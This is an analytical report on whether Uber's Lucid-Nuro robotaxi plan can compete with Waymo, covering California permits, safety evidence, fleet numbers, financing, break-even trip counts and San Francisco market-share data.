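Electrek (2026) reported in May that Nuro still needed two approvals before Uber could offer paid driverless rides, and neither has been reported since. Waymo has all four of the California Public Utilities Commission's autonomous vehicle permits, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*. Uber's permission to run its ordinary ride-hailing business in California does not allow it to charge for driverless rides.

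The permit requirements for employee rides are less clear. EVMagz reported that Nuro's permits did not allow passenger rides without a safety driver. But Uber's employees were already riding with operators in April, before Nuro had the commission's drivered pilot permit, so the commission may treat employees differently from the public.

The timetable looks tight. Nuro has just over four months between its first driverless tests and the end of March 2027 to finish those tests and obtain both approvals. Waymo took almost nine months to get from its driverless pilot permit in November 2022 to permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023. It was one of the first companies to apply, and Nuro may benefit from the agencies' experience since then. The CPUC approved a more recent Waymo request on 14 August, after the company filed it on 28 January and supplemented it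 in May (CPUC, 2026). That was quicker, but even an established operator waited six and a half months.

If the final permit came late, Uber could still launch a limited service on time. It could offer free rides under a driverless pilot permit, or paid rides with a safety operator if both agencies had approved that kind of deployment. Uber could announce either as a launch, but it would not yet have a business comparable to Waymo's.

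The first service area could also cover only part of the Bay Area. The driverless testing permit covered Santa Clara and San Mateo counties at speeds up to 45 miles per hour, according to Electrek. San Francisco is in neither county, and 45 miles per hour is too slow for normal freeway driving. All four current test cities are in Santa Clara County. Unless the DMV widens the permitted area, Uber would have to begin in the suburbs south of San Francisco. Faisal points out that Waymo already sells driverless rides there, so the Lucid would face competition even outside the city.

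California may also change its rules for companies that share the work as Uber and Nuro do. In August 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission opened a review of its robotaxi rules that covers partnerships between AV operators and other passenger carriers (CPUC, 2025). One of its commissioners proposed a decision, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), on 4 September 2026. The review could affect which company must apply for a permit and which one answers to the commission when something goes wrong.

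### What the safety records can show

Waymo has much stronger evidence that its cars are safe. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. Its data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. The paper compares Waymo's crash rate per mile with that of human drivers in similar vehicles, on the same types of road and in the same places.

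Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag. The largest improvement was at intersections, where they had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles. The study's researchers worked for Waymo, which is a reason for some caution, but the crash reports are public, so others can check the counts. Human drivers' crashes are harder to count because people don't report all of them. The study also ended before Waymo opened in most of its current cities, so it can't show how well the cars drive there.

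Nobody can do a similar study of the Lucid yet, because its year of road tests used safety operators, whose job is to prevent crashes. When an operator takes over, engineers can estimate what the car would have done next, but they cannot observe it. A year without a serious crash would therefore be evidence of how safe the car and operator are together.

The early driverless miles will not show much about the car's safety either. If human drivers have roughly four injury crashes per million miles, a car as dangerous as a human driver would have an 82% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one, and a car five times as dangerous would still have a 37% chance. Nuro would need about 750,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its car has a lower rate than human drivers. Its 100 cars could cover that distance in 75 days if each drove 100 miles a day, so Nuro could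 have useful evidence about injuries by the spring of 2027 if the tests go well.

Evidence about deaths takes far longer to collect. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Nuro's fleet is about that size. The 56.7 million miles in the Waymo study were also too few to compare death rates, so Waymo's advantage is clearest for injuries.

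Nuro has operated driverless vehicles before. Its chief executive, Jiajun Zhu, cited "five years of driverless deployments" in a statement carried by the law firm O'Melveny. But TechCrunch reported that the permit Nuro had held for six years covered only a low-speed delivery vehicle, a programme it has since scrapped. That work should help Nuro with tasks such as supervising vehicles remotely. It is weaker evidence that Nuro can safely carry passengers in a large SUV at 45 miles per hour, since a slow delivery robot has more time to stop and has no passengers who could be injured.

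The California DMV's disengagement reports, the state's best-known test statistics, are not much help in comparing the companies. They record when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. A company that tests on quiet streets will have fewer disengagements than one that seeks out difficult junctions, and a cautious operator will intervene more often. The DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They also leave out regular service under a deployment permit, including Waymo's paid rides.

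The DMV proposed replacing these reports with data that should be more useful, including police notices of traffic violations and cases where a car gets stuck during driverless operation. During tests, companies would also report hard braking on faster roads, meaning that a car slows by at least three metres per second (about seven miles per hour) at a rate of more than five metres per second squared. Hard braking happens often enough to measure long before a company has driven the millions of miles needed to compare serious crashes. It is an imperfect measure, since a car may brake hard in response to another driver's mistake.

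Some of the problems with Waymo's cars would barely appear in a count of injuries. They drove past stopped school buses in Austin and blocked a street in Atlanta, which are faults even if no one crashes. In 2026 Waymo also recalled nearly 3,900 cars, close to its whole fleet. Cars in a robotaxi fleet share a driving system, so a fault that appears in a few of them can require a recall of nearly all, and the size of the recall doesn't mean that thousands of cars malfunctioned. A company can often fix a software fault with an update, which is less disruptive than sending every car to a garage.

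The recall is more a reason not to trust any robotaxi company completely than a reason to prefer Nuro. Waymo has found more of its rare problems partly because its cars have driven so far in so many places. Nuro's car has driven much less, so its rare problems have had little chance to appear. It also has to handle the situations that Khosrowshahi listed when criticising Waymo, such as firefighters at work. Nuro has told emergency services in Texas how to deal with a Gravity in driverless mode, starting with calling a hotline and identifying the car to a remote specialist. Nuro has therefore prepared for such incidents, but the instructions don't show how quickly its staff can move a car that is in the way.

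### How far behind Uber is in numbers

Waymo's average of about 18 trips per car per day gives a rough idea of what Uber's smaller fleets could do.

| Fleet | Cars | Trips a day at 18 per car |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all cities, summer 2026 | 4,000 | 72,000 |
| Waymo, San Francisco, September 2026 | 1,200 | 21,600 |
| Uber, all robotaxi partners, 2027 forecast | 2,000 | 36,000 |
| Lucids now in tests | 100 | 1,800 |

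Uber's robotaxis would therefore make about half as many trips in 2027 as Waymo made in the summer of 2026, even counting the Waymos in Uber's app. Waymo's trips doubled between the summers of 2025 and 2026. If they doubled again in a year, Uber's 36,000 a day would be a quarter of Waymo's total.

The forecast 36,000 robotaxi trips a day would be less than 0.1% of Uber's total. Uber had 4.1 billion trips in the third quarter of 2026, including deliveries, or about 45 million a day, according to secwatch.observer. If each car made 30 trips a day, near the top of the range that Khosrowshahi has reported for AVs on Uber, the share would be about 0.13%. Uber will depend almost entirely on human drivers in 2027 whether or not the Lucid succeeds.

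Waymo's national average of 18 trips per car per day may also understate how busy its cars are in established markets. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. That is about 24 a day for each of its roughly 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The figure would be lower if other Waymos were working elsewhere in the state, but 24 is close to the range Khosrowshahi gave for Uber. The Lucid may therefore need more than 18 trips a day to match a Waymo in San Francisco.

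Khosrowshahi's forecast, which ABC Bourse quotes, does not give Waymo's share. If Waymo kept its roughly 500 cars on Uber, the other partners would have to grow from fewer than 200 cars at the end of 2026 to about 1,500 in 2027 to meet the forecast. The Lucids are very unlikely to be among the cars counted for 2026, because the public cannot book one until 2027.

Uber has not said how many of the additional cars would be Lucids. Some could come from companies that already carry its passengers without an operator, such as Motional in Las Vegas. Uber could therefore meet the target with few Lucids, or miss it even if the Bay Area service went well.

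A small fleet is a particular disadvantage in the Bay Area because passengers care how far away the nearest free car is. If cars are scattered at random over an area, the average distance to the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. If Waymo had 12 times as many free cars as Uber in the same area, Uber's nearest car would on average be about 3.5 times as far away as Waymo's.

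Uber can reduce this disadvantage by concentrating its cars in a few neighbourhoods and sending human drivers when no Lucid is nearby. But a customer who wants a driverless ride would still be more likely to get one from Waymo.

The Lucid's long range and fast charging are advantages, because a car that spends less time charging can spend more of the day carrying passengers. Kothari notes that the Gravity can travel up to 450 miles on a charge and add 200 miles in as little as 11 minutes. Those figures are for the consumer model, however, and Lucid has not said how much range the robotaxi loses because its extra equipment adds weight and uses power. A long range would also do little for Uber if the car had to stay within a small area or stood idle for other reasons.

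### Whether Lucid can build enough of them

Lucid should be able to build all the robotaxis that Uber could use in 2027. Partners other than Waymo might have to provide 1,500 cars. Even if Uber wanted half of those, 750 cars, to be Lucids, Lucid could build them in little more than three weeks at its reduced pace of the third quarter of 2026.

Spread over six years, the longer order is also less daunting. Uber's minimum of 10,000 Gravitys averages about 1,670 a year, roughly one in seven of the cars Lucid would build at its third-quarter pace. The test fleet's slow growth, from 75 cars in May to more than 100 in November, is weak evidence of how fast Lucid can build cars, because Nuro needed only enough for its tests.

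Lucid's finances are a greater worry than its capacity. Kothari writes that the company has burned through billions of dollars and struggled to increase sales of its two models, the Air saloon and the Gravity. In November it was offering $15,000 off the Gravity. If too few private buyers want the Gravity, Lucid could stop making it even while Uber wants more.

Robotaxi orders give Lucid a reason to stay in business, and its Saudi majority owner has far more money than an ordinary investor in a struggling carmaker, but Lucid could still fail. Lucid also plans robotaxis for the European ride-hailing company Bolt. That could make its factories busier and its business steadier, but Uber might then have to compete with Bolt for cars.

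Waymo is working with Toyota on a robotaxi based on the bZ4X, an electric SUV, according to GeekRadar. The Lucid has an advantage over Waymo's Jaguar because it leaves the factory with its self-driving hardware installed, but that advantage may not last if Toyota builds the new car in large numbers.

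## Who pays for the cars and whether they can earn it back

Even if the Lucid drives as well as a Waymo, it could lose money, because a robotaxi costs its owner nearly as much on a day in the depot as on a day full of passengers. Uber built its business on cars it did not own, but to launch the Lucid, it has to pay for the cars or find someone else who will.

### How Uber earns on each kind of ride

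When a human driver takes a passenger, Uber keeps a share of the fare and passes the rest to the driver. The driver supplies the car and pays for fuel and repairs. Uber has its own costs, notably insurance, but pays almost nothing while a driver waits for a request. On Uber's August 2026 call, Krishnamurthy said the rides business had an operating margin of 7.6%. If that is a share of gross bookings, Uber makes a little over $1 on a $15 fare.

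On Uber's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Khosrowshahi described three ways to pay for robotaxis. In the "agency model", Uber and the robotaxi company share the fare, much as Uber and its drivers do. In the "merchant model", Uber pays the robotaxi company a fixed amount per trip or per day and keeps whatever passengers pay beyond that. In the third, Uber or a financing partner buys the car and pays a monthly or per-mile licence fee for the driving system. He expected Uber to use all three within five years, but would not say which one applies to Waymo.

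| Ride | What Uber earns | Who bears the cost of an idle car |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver | A share of the fare | The driver |
| Partner's robotaxi, agency model | A share of the fare | The partner |
| Partner's robotaxi, merchant model | The fare minus a fixed payment | Uber if it pays by the day, the partner if it pays by the trip |
| Robotaxi that Uber owns | The fare minus the licence and running costs | Uber |
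| Robotaxi that a financing partner owns | Depends on the deal | The owner, unless Uber guarantees its income |

Paying a partner daily for a car puts Uber in much the same position as owning it, except that Uber doesn't have to buy it. Khosrowshahi considers this an advantage because Uber's many customers let it promise a partner more income than a smaller app could. But the promise is risky if Uber overestimates demand in the streets where that partner's cars can drive.

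With the Lucid, Uber has chosen to license the software and buy at least some of the cars. Its finance chief at the time, Prashanth Mahendra-Rajah, said on the 2025 call that this would "probably yield better economics" for Uber, but gave no figures. Szumski prefers partnerships in which Uber owns no cars. The two views are compatible, since Uber could earn more from each Lucid trip but tie up a lot of money to do so.

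Owning cars also gives Uber a reason to favour them. If a Lucid and a partner's robotaxi are equally close to a passenger, Uber loses more by leaving the Lucid idle. A robotaxi company that shares fares with Uber might therefore want a guaranteed number of trips before it sends cars to a city where Uber has its own.

### What the $10 billion would buy

In remarks prepared for the August 2026 call, Khosrowshahi said Uber expected to commit more than $10 billion to AVs "over the coming years", as Yildirim reported. Krishnamurthy added that most of this was for partnerships Uber had already announced. Some of the money buys shares in Uber's partners, and the rest supports the service, including depots, fleet operations and orders for cars.

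Uber did not say how much would go to each. Outlook Business' *Uber’s $10 Bn Robotaxi Push Takes on Tesla, Waymo* cites a Reuters estimate of more than $7.5 billion for fleets and about $2.5 billion for shares. Uber has put $500 million into Lucid and, according to Vimal (2026) in *Uber reportedly commits $500m to robotaxi startup Nuro*, close to $500 million into Nuro, including funding that depends on milestones. Fortune (2026) reported that it would invest up to $1.25 billion in Rivian. Together these come to about $2.25 billion, which is consistent with the estimate for shares. There is no published total for depots, although Yildirim points to an earlier plan to spend more than $100 million on charging stations.

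Uber aims for a fleet of 120,000 driverless vehicles in 15 or more cities, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Next Web. On the August call, Krishnamurthy spoke of "about 120,000 vehicle commitments" to deliver over the next few years.

"Commitments" seems too strong a word for some of these. Lucid's 35,000 cars and Rivian's 50,000 would make up 85,000 of the 120,000, but Fortune reports that 40,000 of the Rivians are only an option for 2030. Khosrowshahi has also mentioned an initial 5,000 vehicles from the carmaker Stellantis. Uber has not published a full list, so it is unclear how many of the 120,000 it must buy.

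The $10 billion comes to about $83,000 for each of the 120,000 vehicles, but it also has to pay for shares in Nuro. The estimated $7.5 billion for fleets comes to $62,500 per vehicle, and it has to cover depots too. That is less than the $70,000 to $80,000 that Khosrowshahi said in August the Lucid could cost. His price may not include all the self-driving equipment, since the Financial Times' earlier estimate of about $100,000 a car included Nuro's sensors.

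| Average price | Cost of 120,000 cars | Compared with $7.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $7.2 billion | $0.3 billion left for depots |
| $75,000 | $9 billion | $1.5 billion short |
| $100,000 | $12 billion | $4.5 billion short |

The average price could fall, because most of the Lucids on order are the cheaper Midsize and Khosrowshahi expects Rivian's robotaxi to be inexpensive to build. But if each car lasted five years, a fleet of 120,000 would need 24,000 replacements a year, costing $1.8 billion at $75,000 each. The $10 billion could start such a fleet but not replace the cars as they wear out, so other companies would have to pay for many of them.

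The bill for the next year is much smaller. In April 2026 S&P Global wrote that Uber intended to have 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027, but in November Uber forecast a little over 2,000. If Waymo supplied 500 of those and Uber bought the rest at $75,000 each, Uber would spend about $113 million. It therefore has time to find other buyers before it needs tens of thousands of cars.

### Whether Uber can afford it

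Uber's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment, exceeded $10 billion over 12 months for the first time in the summer of 2026, according to Uber (2026). Its whole autonomous vehicle commitment is therefore about equal to one year's free cash flow. Assuming Uber spends the money evenly over five years, it would use about a fifth of that cash flow each year. Uber generated another $2.54 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter, ABC Bourse reports.

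Uber's planned spending on autonomous vehicles (AVs) has grown since 2025. Reuters' *Uber in talks with banks, private equity firms to fund robotaxi expansion* (2025) reported that Uber intended to spend a "modest" part of its roughly $7 billion in annual cash flow on them. On a call that August, Mahendra-Rajah said AV investments would be much smaller than the money Uber returned to shareholders. Uber had just authorised another $20 billion in share buybacks and planned to spend at least half its cash flow on buybacks. A year later, its AV commitment was half the size of the $20 billion authorisation.

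Uber is also buying the food-delivery company Delivery Hero for $14.8 billion, nearly three times the $5.4 billion in unrestricted cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June. Pulse 2.0's *Uber Adds More First-Time Users Than Any Period In Five Years* gives that cash figure and reports that Uber spent $3.53 billion on its own shares in the first half of 2026, but only about $518 million of it in the second quarter. OTP Bank's *Uber* predicts that the Delivery Hero purchase will leave less money for buybacks. The bank thinks reinvesting is the better use of that money but warns shareholders to expect a longer wait for their return.

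Uber also planned to raise money for AV investments by selling some of its minority stakes in other companies. Changes in the value of Uber's holdings added $1.6 billion to its pre-tax profit in the second quarter of 2026 and, according to secwatch.observer, subtracted $476 million in the third. These paper gains and losses cover all its holdings, not just AV companies, but they suggest that Uber can't count on a fixed sum from selling stakes.

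Uber can afford $10 billion, and over enough years it could probably buy most of the 120,000 cars as well. But shareholders would receive less of its cash, and Uber would own a fleet that lost value every year. Its executives would prefer to share those costs.

### Passing the cars to other owners

Uber plans to buy some of the first cars itself, show how much they earn and then bring in outside money. On Uber's November 2025 call, Khosrowshahi compared the eventual owners to real estate investment trusts, companies that own property such as hotels and pay most of the income to their shareholders. Private equity firms or publicly traded companies could own robotaxis in a similar way, while Uber supplied the passengers.

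In August 2025, Uber was already talking to private equity firms and banks about financing the cars. Khosrowshahi said there would be "plenty of financing to go around" once Uber had proved how much a car could earn in a day. A year later, Krishnamurthy said Uber was working with outside investors on how to structure the financing, but did not announce a deal. The slow progress is understandable. No member of the public had yet paid for a ride in a Lucid robotaxi, so investors had no earnings to examine.

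Krishnamurthy also said that Uber's partners had raised $2.50 from other investors for every dollar Uber had put into them. This is encouraging for developers such as Nuro, but it is little evidence that investors will finance fleets. People buy shares in a young software company hoping it will become far more valuable, whereas a robotaxi loses value, so its buyer needs to earn enough from it before it wears out.

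The comparison with hotels is also imperfect because a hotel can last for decades, while a Lucid robotaxi may last only a few years. A hotel's owner can hire another chain if one leaves, but the robotaxi needs Nuro's software to drive itself and takes bookings only through Uber. If Uber stopped sending it passengers, the owner might have little more than a used SUV with expensive sensors.

If outside investors bought the cars, Uber would need less cash but might still bear most of the risk. Investors could ask Uber to guarantee a minimum income for each car, which Uber would have to pay even when the car was idle. If they accepted a share of fares instead, they would take on more of the risk and would probably want a higher return.

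The minimum orders add to that risk. Purchases by Uber's fleet partners count toward the minimum in Lucid's contract, and Fortune reports that "Uber, or its fleet partners" would buy the first 10,000 Rivians. When an analyst asked on the August 2025 call how many of the 20,000 Lucids then on order Uber would buy itself, Mahendra-Rajah declined to give a number. If too few partners agree to buy cars, Uber may have to buy more than it wants or negotiate a smaller order.

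### How long Uber expects to lose money

In November 2025 Khosrowshahi warned that AVs would not be profitable "for a few years". He said every new Uber product loses money at first. Uber spends money to attract enough drivers or vehicles, the service becomes more reliable, and customers use it more and are willing to pay more for it. In the meantime, profitable products such as premium rides cover the losses.

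Uber has some evidence that this works. Mahendra-Rajah said on the same call that its delivery business had raised its profit margin, before interest, tax and some other costs, from just over 2% of bookings in late 2023 to almost 4%. Khosrowshahi said Uber could make its other new products profitable "tomorrow" if it wanted, presumably by raising prices or cutting incentives. But a fleet of robotaxis is harder to make profitable, because Uber can't reduce what it has already paid for the cars.

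Uber has not since given a date for making a profit on AVs. Krishnamurthy said in August 2026 that AVs would affect Uber's profits as their numbers grew, and promised to estimate the effect closer to the time. In November, ABC Bourse quoted Krishnamurthy as saying that Uber would hold its AV investments to demanding standards. That may reassure shareholders that Uber will avoid waste, but Khosrowshahi's warning still applies.

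### How many trips a car needs

A robotaxi breaks even when the money left from its fares covers the costs that its owner pays every day:

**Trips needed per day = fixed cost per day ÷ (fare − cost per trip)**

The companies have not published most of the figures for the Lucid. In the example below, the price comes from Uber, and the other figures are assumptions to show how the calculation works.

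| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the car | $75,000 | Middle of Khosrowshahi's range |
| Working life | 5 years, with no resale value | Assumption |
| Insurance | $30 a day | Assumption |
| Cleaning and depot | $40 a day | Assumption |
| Remote support | $30 a day | Assumption |
| Fare | $15 | Assumption |
| Charging | $1 a trip | Assumption |
| Tyres and repairs | $1 a trip | Assumption |
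| Software licence | $2 a trip | Assumption |
| Payments and customer service | $1 a trip | Assumption |

The assumed fare is close to Uber's worldwide average for rides and deliveries combined, which was about $14.60 in the third quarter of 2026 (bookings divided by trips). Rides in San Francisco may well cost more.

Spread over five years, the car costs about $41 a day. Insurance, cleaning, the depot and remote support bring the fixed cost to $141 a day. Each trip earns $10 after its own costs, so the car needs about 14 trips a day to break even. The next table shows how the break-even number changes with the price of the car, and what the owner would gain or lose each day at three levels of use.

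| Price of car | Trips needed | Result at 10 trips | Result at 18 trips | Result at 25 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 12.7 | −$27 | +$53 | +$123 |
| $75,000 | 14.1 | −$41 | +$39 | +$109 |
| $100,000 | 15.5 | −$55 | +$25 | +$95 |

Doubling the price of a car from $50,000 to $100,000 adds fewer than three trips to the number it needs each day to break even, because the owner spreads the cost over five years. Cutting the fare from $15 to $12 would add about six, so a price war with Waymo could hurt Uber more than an expensive car would. If insurance, cleaning, the depot and remote support cost $200 a day instead of $100, a $75,000 car would need 24 trips a day.

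These assumptions are probably too favourable. Khosrowshahi says AVs on Uber often make 25 or more trips a day, which would be comfortably profitable in this example, yet he also expects them to lose money for years. At $10 a trip, a $75,000 car making 25 trips a day would lose money only if its other fixed costs exceeded $209 a day, more than twice the amount assumed here. His forecast may include the cost of launching services and of running fleets too small to use their depots and staff efficiently.

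Empty driving makes it harder for a car to earn back its cost. S&P Global points out that every robotaxi has to travel from one passenger's destination to the next passenger's pick-up. The owner pays for electricity and tyres on those empty miles, and for the software too if Nuro charges by the mile. If this added $1.50 to the cost of each trip, the car would need almost 17 trips a day.

Uber also needs to do better than break even on the cars, because it can already earn money from human drivers without buying any. Suppose it keeps $3 from a $15 ride after paying the driver and the insurance. A $75,000 Lucid would have to make about 20 trips a day to earn Uber more than human drivers would on the same trips. It would need fewer if some passengers took a ride only because they could get a robotaxi.

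An outside owner who gave Uber $3 from each fare would also need 20 trips a day to recover the car's costs. The owner would need 23 to earn 10% a year on the purchase price as well. Investors will therefore want good evidence that Uber can keep the cars that busy.

### Whether Uber keeps robotaxis busier

Uber's best-known evidence that robotaxis can earn back their cost comes from its August 2025 call, when Khosrowshahi said that the average Waymo in both Austin and Atlanta was "busier than 99% of our drivers" in completed trips per day. He treated this as a good sign for the Lucid, because a car that busy could bring in enough money to attract investors.

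The comparison leaves out how long the drivers work. Many drive for Uber part-time, whereas a robotaxi can run day and night, stopping only for charging and cleaning. Suppose a driver completes 10 trips in five hours and a robotaxi completes 25 in 20 hours. The robotaxi makes more trips that day, but only 1.25 an hour, compared with the driver's two. Trips per available hour would be a fairer measure of how busy Uber keeps each car.

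It also leaves out the length and price of the trips. A car that stays near the centre of Austin and never goes to the airport can fit many short rides into a day, but may earn less from each. Khosrowshahi acknowledged in August 2026 that AVs are still somewhat slower than human drivers, which limits how many trips they can make.

A small fleet is also easier to keep busy. When Austin had only about 100 Waymos in the summer of 2025, Uber could give them rides that human drivers would otherwise have taken. That gets harder as the number of robotaxis grows, particularly at quiet times. Austin now has more than 300 Waymos, but in August 2026 Khosrowshahi gave only a general range for trips per day on Uber, without a separate figure for Austin.

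Fintool, a financial research site, reports that Khosrowshahi used public data to claim that AVs on Uber make 30% more trips per day than those of companies working alone. The hybrid network makes this plausible, and the figure roughly fits the gap between Waymo's national average of 18 trips and the mid-20s on Uber. But Waymo's cars in California make about 24 a day without Uber, so Uber's app may not explain the difference.

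The fairest test would compare the same kind of car, in the same city and at the same time, on Uber's app and on Waymo's. The companies could have published this comparison for Phoenix, where both apps offered Waymos for more than two years, although Uber had only about a dozen cars there. They could make a better comparison in Austin and Atlanta after January 2028, if Waymo leaves enough cars on Uber. Uber will have to decide how many Lucids to buy before then.

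## Whether riders will choose Uber's app or the robotaxi company's

How busy Uber can keep its Lucids depends partly on which app riders open. Khosrowshahi expects them to keep opening Uber's. In Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026), he argued that AVs would change how companies supply trips but not how they bring customers together. He said reliability, combined with competitive prices, best determines whether customers stay satisfied. On this view, most people care more about getting a car soon than about who or what drives it, so they will choose the app with the shortest wait.

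Riders may also prefer an app that works everywhere. About 40% of Uber's American riders take trips outside their home city, and its 20 largest cities bring in only 30% of its American bookings. A customer who flies to a town without robotaxis still needs an app with human drivers.

Waymo expects people who want a driverless car to book directly with the company that runs it. Mawakana's complaint about the "crapshoot" in Uber's app matters commercially only if many riders care which kind of car they get.

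### Waymo's share of rides in San Francisco

San Francisco is a good place to compare the two claims because Uber and Waymo compete there through separate apps. The best public figures on their shares come from research firms that track spending by a sample of people. YipitData uses emailed receipts. The venture capital firm BOND says YipitData's panel includes more than a million American email accounts used for purchases each month, and that it counts only paid rides. Earnest Analytics uses card payments.

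Waymo grew quickly at first. Donnelly's *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco* (2025) reports that in August 2023 Uber had 66% of the market within the area Waymo served, and Lyft had the rest. By the end of 2024 Uber had fallen to 55%, and Waymo and Lyft each had 22%. The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) cites a later YipitData estimate that put Waymo at 27%, ahead of Lyft.

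The newest estimate is much lower. YipitData put Waymo's share of gross bookings in San Francisco at 15% in June 2026, compared with 15% in Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), on a Russian technology site, summarises the Business Insider report that gave these figures.

| Date | Area and measure | Waymo | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
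| August 2023 | Trips within Waymo's area (Donnelly) | 0% | 66% | 34% |
| End of 2024 | Trips within Waymo's area (Donnelly) | 22% | 55% | 22% |
| Spring 2025 | Bookings within Waymo's area (YipitData) | 27% | – | – |
| June 2026 | Bookings, after Waymo's area had grown (YipitData) | 15% | – | – |

Waymo's estimated share has fallen by almost half since 2025, but Darth Sahara warns that the area the estimates cover changed as Waymo expanded. That could explain some or all of the fall. Suppose people spend $100 million on rides in Waymo's original area, and Waymo gets $27 million of it. Waymo then expands into another area where people also spend $100 million, but it has just started there and earns only $3 million. Its share falls from 27% to 15%, although it earns more than before.

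Even in 2025, Waymo's measured share depended heavily on the area chosen. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025) put Waymo's share of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco at just over 14% in early January, compared with the 22% that Donnelly reports for Waymo's own area a few weeks before. Waymo's ride counts also don't suggest a collapse. Hubbard describes the summer of 2026 as sluggish, but September was Waymo's busiest month yet in California.

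Both kinds of panel have weaknesses. People who let a company read their receipts may not be typical passengers, and a panel can miss trips that an employer pays for. A company's share of spending can also differ from its share of trips. If Waymo's rides cost 15% more than its rivals', a 15% share of spending would be only about 13% of trips.

In Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Khosrowshahi said Uber's share in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix was higher than a year earlier, both across each city and within the areas that robotaxis serve, but he gave no percentages. The increase within those areas could come partly from their expansion into neighbourhoods where Waymo is new and Uber is strong. The citywide increase is better evidence that Uber is gaining ground, since it shouldn't depend on Waymo's boundaries. If Waymo also grew faster than the market, Lyft must have lost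 share. But Uber's prices fell more in San Francisco and Los Angeles than in most of the country, so it may have won some customers by charging less.

### Price and waiting times

Uber estimated that robotaxi trips in San Francisco in late 2025 generally cost at least 15% more than an equivalent UberX and had average waits at least 25% longer than Uber's. This supports Uber's claim to be more convenient, but it also supports Waymo's claim about riders, because many people were choosing Waymo even though it cost more and took longer to arrive. Anyone who would have tipped a human driver 15% didn't face the price difference but still had to wait longer.

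Uber has an interest in the comparison, so independent price data are useful. Obi, a price-comparison company, simulated more than 94,000 ride requests in the Bay Area, starting in late November 2025. New Market Pitch's *How's Waymo doing these days*, which cites TechCrunch's report on the data, concludes that price is becoming less of an obstacle for Waymo. Simulated requests allow price comparisons at the same time and place, but they can't show which car a real passenger would have taken.

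Robotaxis in Los Angeles cost about 20% less than an UberX, by Uber's estimate, yet each made only about half as many trips a day as in San Francisco. Khosrowshahi thinks San Francisco is unusually favourable to robotaxis because it is dense and wealthy, with short trips and mild weather. That is a good reason not to assume Waymo will do as well elsewhere. Still, by June 2026 Waymo's share of bookings in Los Angeles had reached San Francisco's level, despite the city's sprawl.

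Waymo could shorten its waits by adding cars, but Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars already drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, though some of those miles are on the way to a pick-up. Uber can call on human drivers at busy times, so its advantage in waiting times will probably last longest on Saturday nights and after big events.

### Whether Waymo takes trips from Uber

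A person who takes a Waymo might otherwise have taken an Uber, caught a bus, driven or stayed at home. Market shares don't show which, so it is more useful to follow the same people before and after they try Waymo.

Earnest Analytics found from card payments that Uber customers spent an average of $189 with Uber in the quarter before their first Waymo ride and $174 four quarters after it. The firm concluded that Waymo was taking money from Uber. But it did not compare these customers with Uber customers who had never used Waymo, whose spending might also have fallen.

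YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) makes that comparison among established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix. It compares 268 people who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used it.

| January–June, 2025 to 2026 | People who started using Waymo | People who never used it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in Uber trips | −13.8% | −13.2% |
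| All ride-hailing trips per person | 22.8 to 25.3 | 12.9 to 11.4 |

Uber trips fell by almost the same proportion in both groups, so the study found no sign that Waymo had caused the fall. The decline doesn't mean that Uber is shrinking either, because the study follows people who already used Uber in 2025, some of whom were bound to use it less, and leaves out new customers.

The simplest reading is that Waymo mostly added trips, though it may have replaced some Lyft trips. But the people who tried Waymo had already been taking 72% more Uber trips than the others, and something else, such as a new job, may have led them to travel more. Without Waymo, their Uber trips might have held steady or increased, in which case Waymo did replace some of them. YipitData warns that its results are associations, and 268 early customers are a small sample for predicting what millions will do.

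Uber's trips in San Francisco also grew faster in 2025 than in the rest of the United States. Khosrowshahi takes this as evidence that robotaxis enlarge the whole market. It at least suggests that not every Waymo trip replaces an Uber trip, but Uber might have grown even faster without Waymo.

Waymo may have taken some passengers from Uber and Lyft drivers in Los Angeles. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports that Gridwise, a company that analyses drivers' data, found that drivers there have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. As in Atlanta, an increase in the number of drivers could also explain the decline.

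### What riders do in Austin and Atlanta

Riders in Austin and Atlanta can book Waymos only through Uber, so their behaviour is little evidence of which app they would prefer. The 4.9-star average in Austin in June 2025 suggests that passengers liked the rides, but it leaves out people who declined a Waymo and those who wanted one but got a human driver.

Uber seems to have helped Waymo find passengers quickly. CleanTechnica (2025) cites YipitData figures showing that Waymo started much faster in Austin than it had in earlier cities. Waymo was also better known by then, so Uber's customers may not explain all of the difference. If the 500 or so Waymos in Austin and Atlanta each made 25 trips a day, in line with Khosrowshahi's figures for AVs on Uber, they would make about 12,500 trips a day, roughly a quarter of Waymo's total in California.

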